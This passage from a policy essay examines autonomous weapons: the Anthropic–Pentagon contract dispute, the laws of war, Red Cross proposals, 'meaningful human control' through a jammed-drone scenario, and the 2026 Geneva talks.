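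In practice, OpenAI may have kept more control than Anthropic had. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. A model in the cloud can't fly a drone that has lost its connection, but it could still choose targets for a connected one. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

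### An elected government or a supplier?

Palmer Luckey of Anduril took the Pentagon's side in February, asking whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. The question is fair, since voters can remove a president but have no say over Amodei. If every supplier added its own conditions, officers would have to check a dozen contracts before an operation, and a company could use its terms to oppose a war that Congress had approved. Amodei accepted much of this argument, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

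"Any lawful use" leaves most of the decision about autonomous weapons to the officials who want to use them, because no American statute forbids these weapons and the department can rewrite its own directive restraining them. Congress could settle the matter with a law, which would have much more democratic legitimacy than either Hegseth's memo or Anthropic's terms.

One argument for letting the supplier set limits is that a company that has tested a model for years may know better than a new user when it will fail, just as a helicopter maker knows how much its aircraft can lift. Sellers are also ordinarily free to turn down work. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and Lin wrote that the department is free to choose one. So the Pentagon could have switched vendors without punishing Anthropic.

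A supplier's refusal is a weak limit on weapons. When Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over the work. Google also promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. A company can change its terms without a public process whenever its leaders or finances change.

The dispute split the techno-optimists. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the groups that filed briefs for Anthropic included the Institute for Progress and Roots of Progress, which promote faster technological progress, and the industry association TechNet. Dwarkesh Patel joined them. The docket shows one brief for the Pentagon, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. Anyone who shares Andreessen's dislike of "statism" has reason to worry if the government can blacklist a company for declining a contract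 term.

### What the laws of war already require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. Attackers must distinguish between military targets and civilians. They may not attack if they expect harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether each new weapon would be legal. The United States never ratified it but carries out such checks under its own policy.

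These duties fall on people, and a commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack can't judge whether the attack is proportionate. Existing law therefore already rules out some uses of such weapons, but it doesn't limit how long a weapon may search unsupervised or settle whether a machine may select a human being as a target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, proposed new rules in 2021:

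- A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
- Limits on all the others, covering the kinds of target, the length of time, the area, and the situations in which armies may use them. An operator should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

One practical reason for treating people differently from equipment is that a soldier can surrender or fall wounded within seconds, and it is then illegal to attack him. A missile in flight doesn't change its status like that. The committee also shares Heyns's moral objection that a machine should not decide who dies.

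Many campaigners put the goal more broadly, as "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. Such control requires a person to understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it more exactly in 2018. In their account, a system is under control if it responds to the relevant human reasons for acting, and if its actions can be traced to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. By that test, an officer may not have control if he approves a target in 20 seconds because a computer suggested it.

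American negotiators prefer their own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," which has been central to the US position at the United Nations, according to the think tank CNAS (2023).

### A drone that loses its radio link

The two phrases sound alike but can lead to different results. Suppose an operator sends an armed drone towards an enemy armoured vehicle near a town and marks the vehicle on a screen. Twenty seconds before impact, jamming cuts the radio link.

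Suppose the drone keeps flying at the marked vehicle. Under the directive it is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target and the software only steers. A rule of meaningful human control would normally allow this too, because the operator saw the vehicle, decided to attack it and can answer for the decision. Civilians are still in some danger, because nobody can call the drone off if a bus pulls up. If there is a 1% chance in any ten seconds that civilians come within range, the chance over 20 seconds is about 2%.

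Now suppose the vehicle disappears into a barn. The drone searches for ten minutes, finds another vehicle of the same model, and attacks that one. The chance that civilians have come within range at some point is about 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). No person chose the second vehicle or knew what was near it, so the attack would violate the requirement for meaningful human control.

Under the directive, a drone built to do this is an autonomous weapon, and officials may approve it if they are satisfied that the ten minutes and the area searched are within the commander's intentions. If the search went outside those intentions, the drone would have to stop, because it has no link through which to ask an operator. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed not to select new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version dropped this explicit safeguard, though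 the practical change may be small because a drone designed to choose new targets still needs approval as an autonomous weapon.

| After the link fails, the drone | Meaningful human control | US directive | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the vehicle the operator marked | Normally allowed | Allowed without senior review | Normally allowed |
| Finds and hits another vehicle | Forbidden | Allowed with senior approval or a waiver | Allowed only within strict limits on time, place and supervision |
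| Finds and attacks soldiers | Forbidden | Allowed with senior approval or a waiver | Forbidden |

The Red Cross's proposal requires supervision, which would be hard with a drone that has lost its link, so the proposal might also amount to a ban in the second row. The rules have the same result in the first row. The evidence for AI guidance is also best there, since the Ukrainian drones steered themselves to targets that their pilots had chosen.

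### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty they used to ban blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. On 21 November 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

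The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules. It says existing law is sufficient and wants to keep the talks within the convention, where it can block the result. Most governments want to go further. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia among the three opposed. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution.

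The two-year timetable is faster than the American proposal, but it matters less than whether the text will be legally binding, which is undecided. A non-binding text could still help armies agree on good practice and make it harder for a government to defend a reckless weapon. But a government that violated it would be breaking the law only if it also broke one of the older rules.

Techno-optimists who build weapons mostly reject a treaty on AI weapons. In a 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, Luckey said that America's adversaries were waging a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into giving up AI weapons. Russia's votes at the UN don't fit that account. China's record fits a little better because China has spoken in favour of a ban, but it defines the banned weapons so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify.

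Luckey also asked what is moral about using bigger bombs because the rules forbid a precise weapon that can withstand jamming. This is a good argument against banning all autonomy. It is much weaker against a rule that lets a drone finish an attack its operator has chosen but doesn't let it look for another target.

Verification is a harder problem for supporters of a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, and the two look the same from outside. Detecting that change is harder than finding a large data centre. Investigators could examine records after a suspicious attack, if the attacker kept them and handed them over. The laws of war have always depended largely on armies training and punishing their own soldiers, which restrains some governments much more than others. Palantir's warning that adversaries won't pause is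 most persuasive on verification.

If the talks in Geneva fail, willing governments could write a treaty without the others, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but most other countries did, and many of them destroyed their stocks. In 2025 five members near Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) began to withdraw because they thought they might need mines against an invasion.
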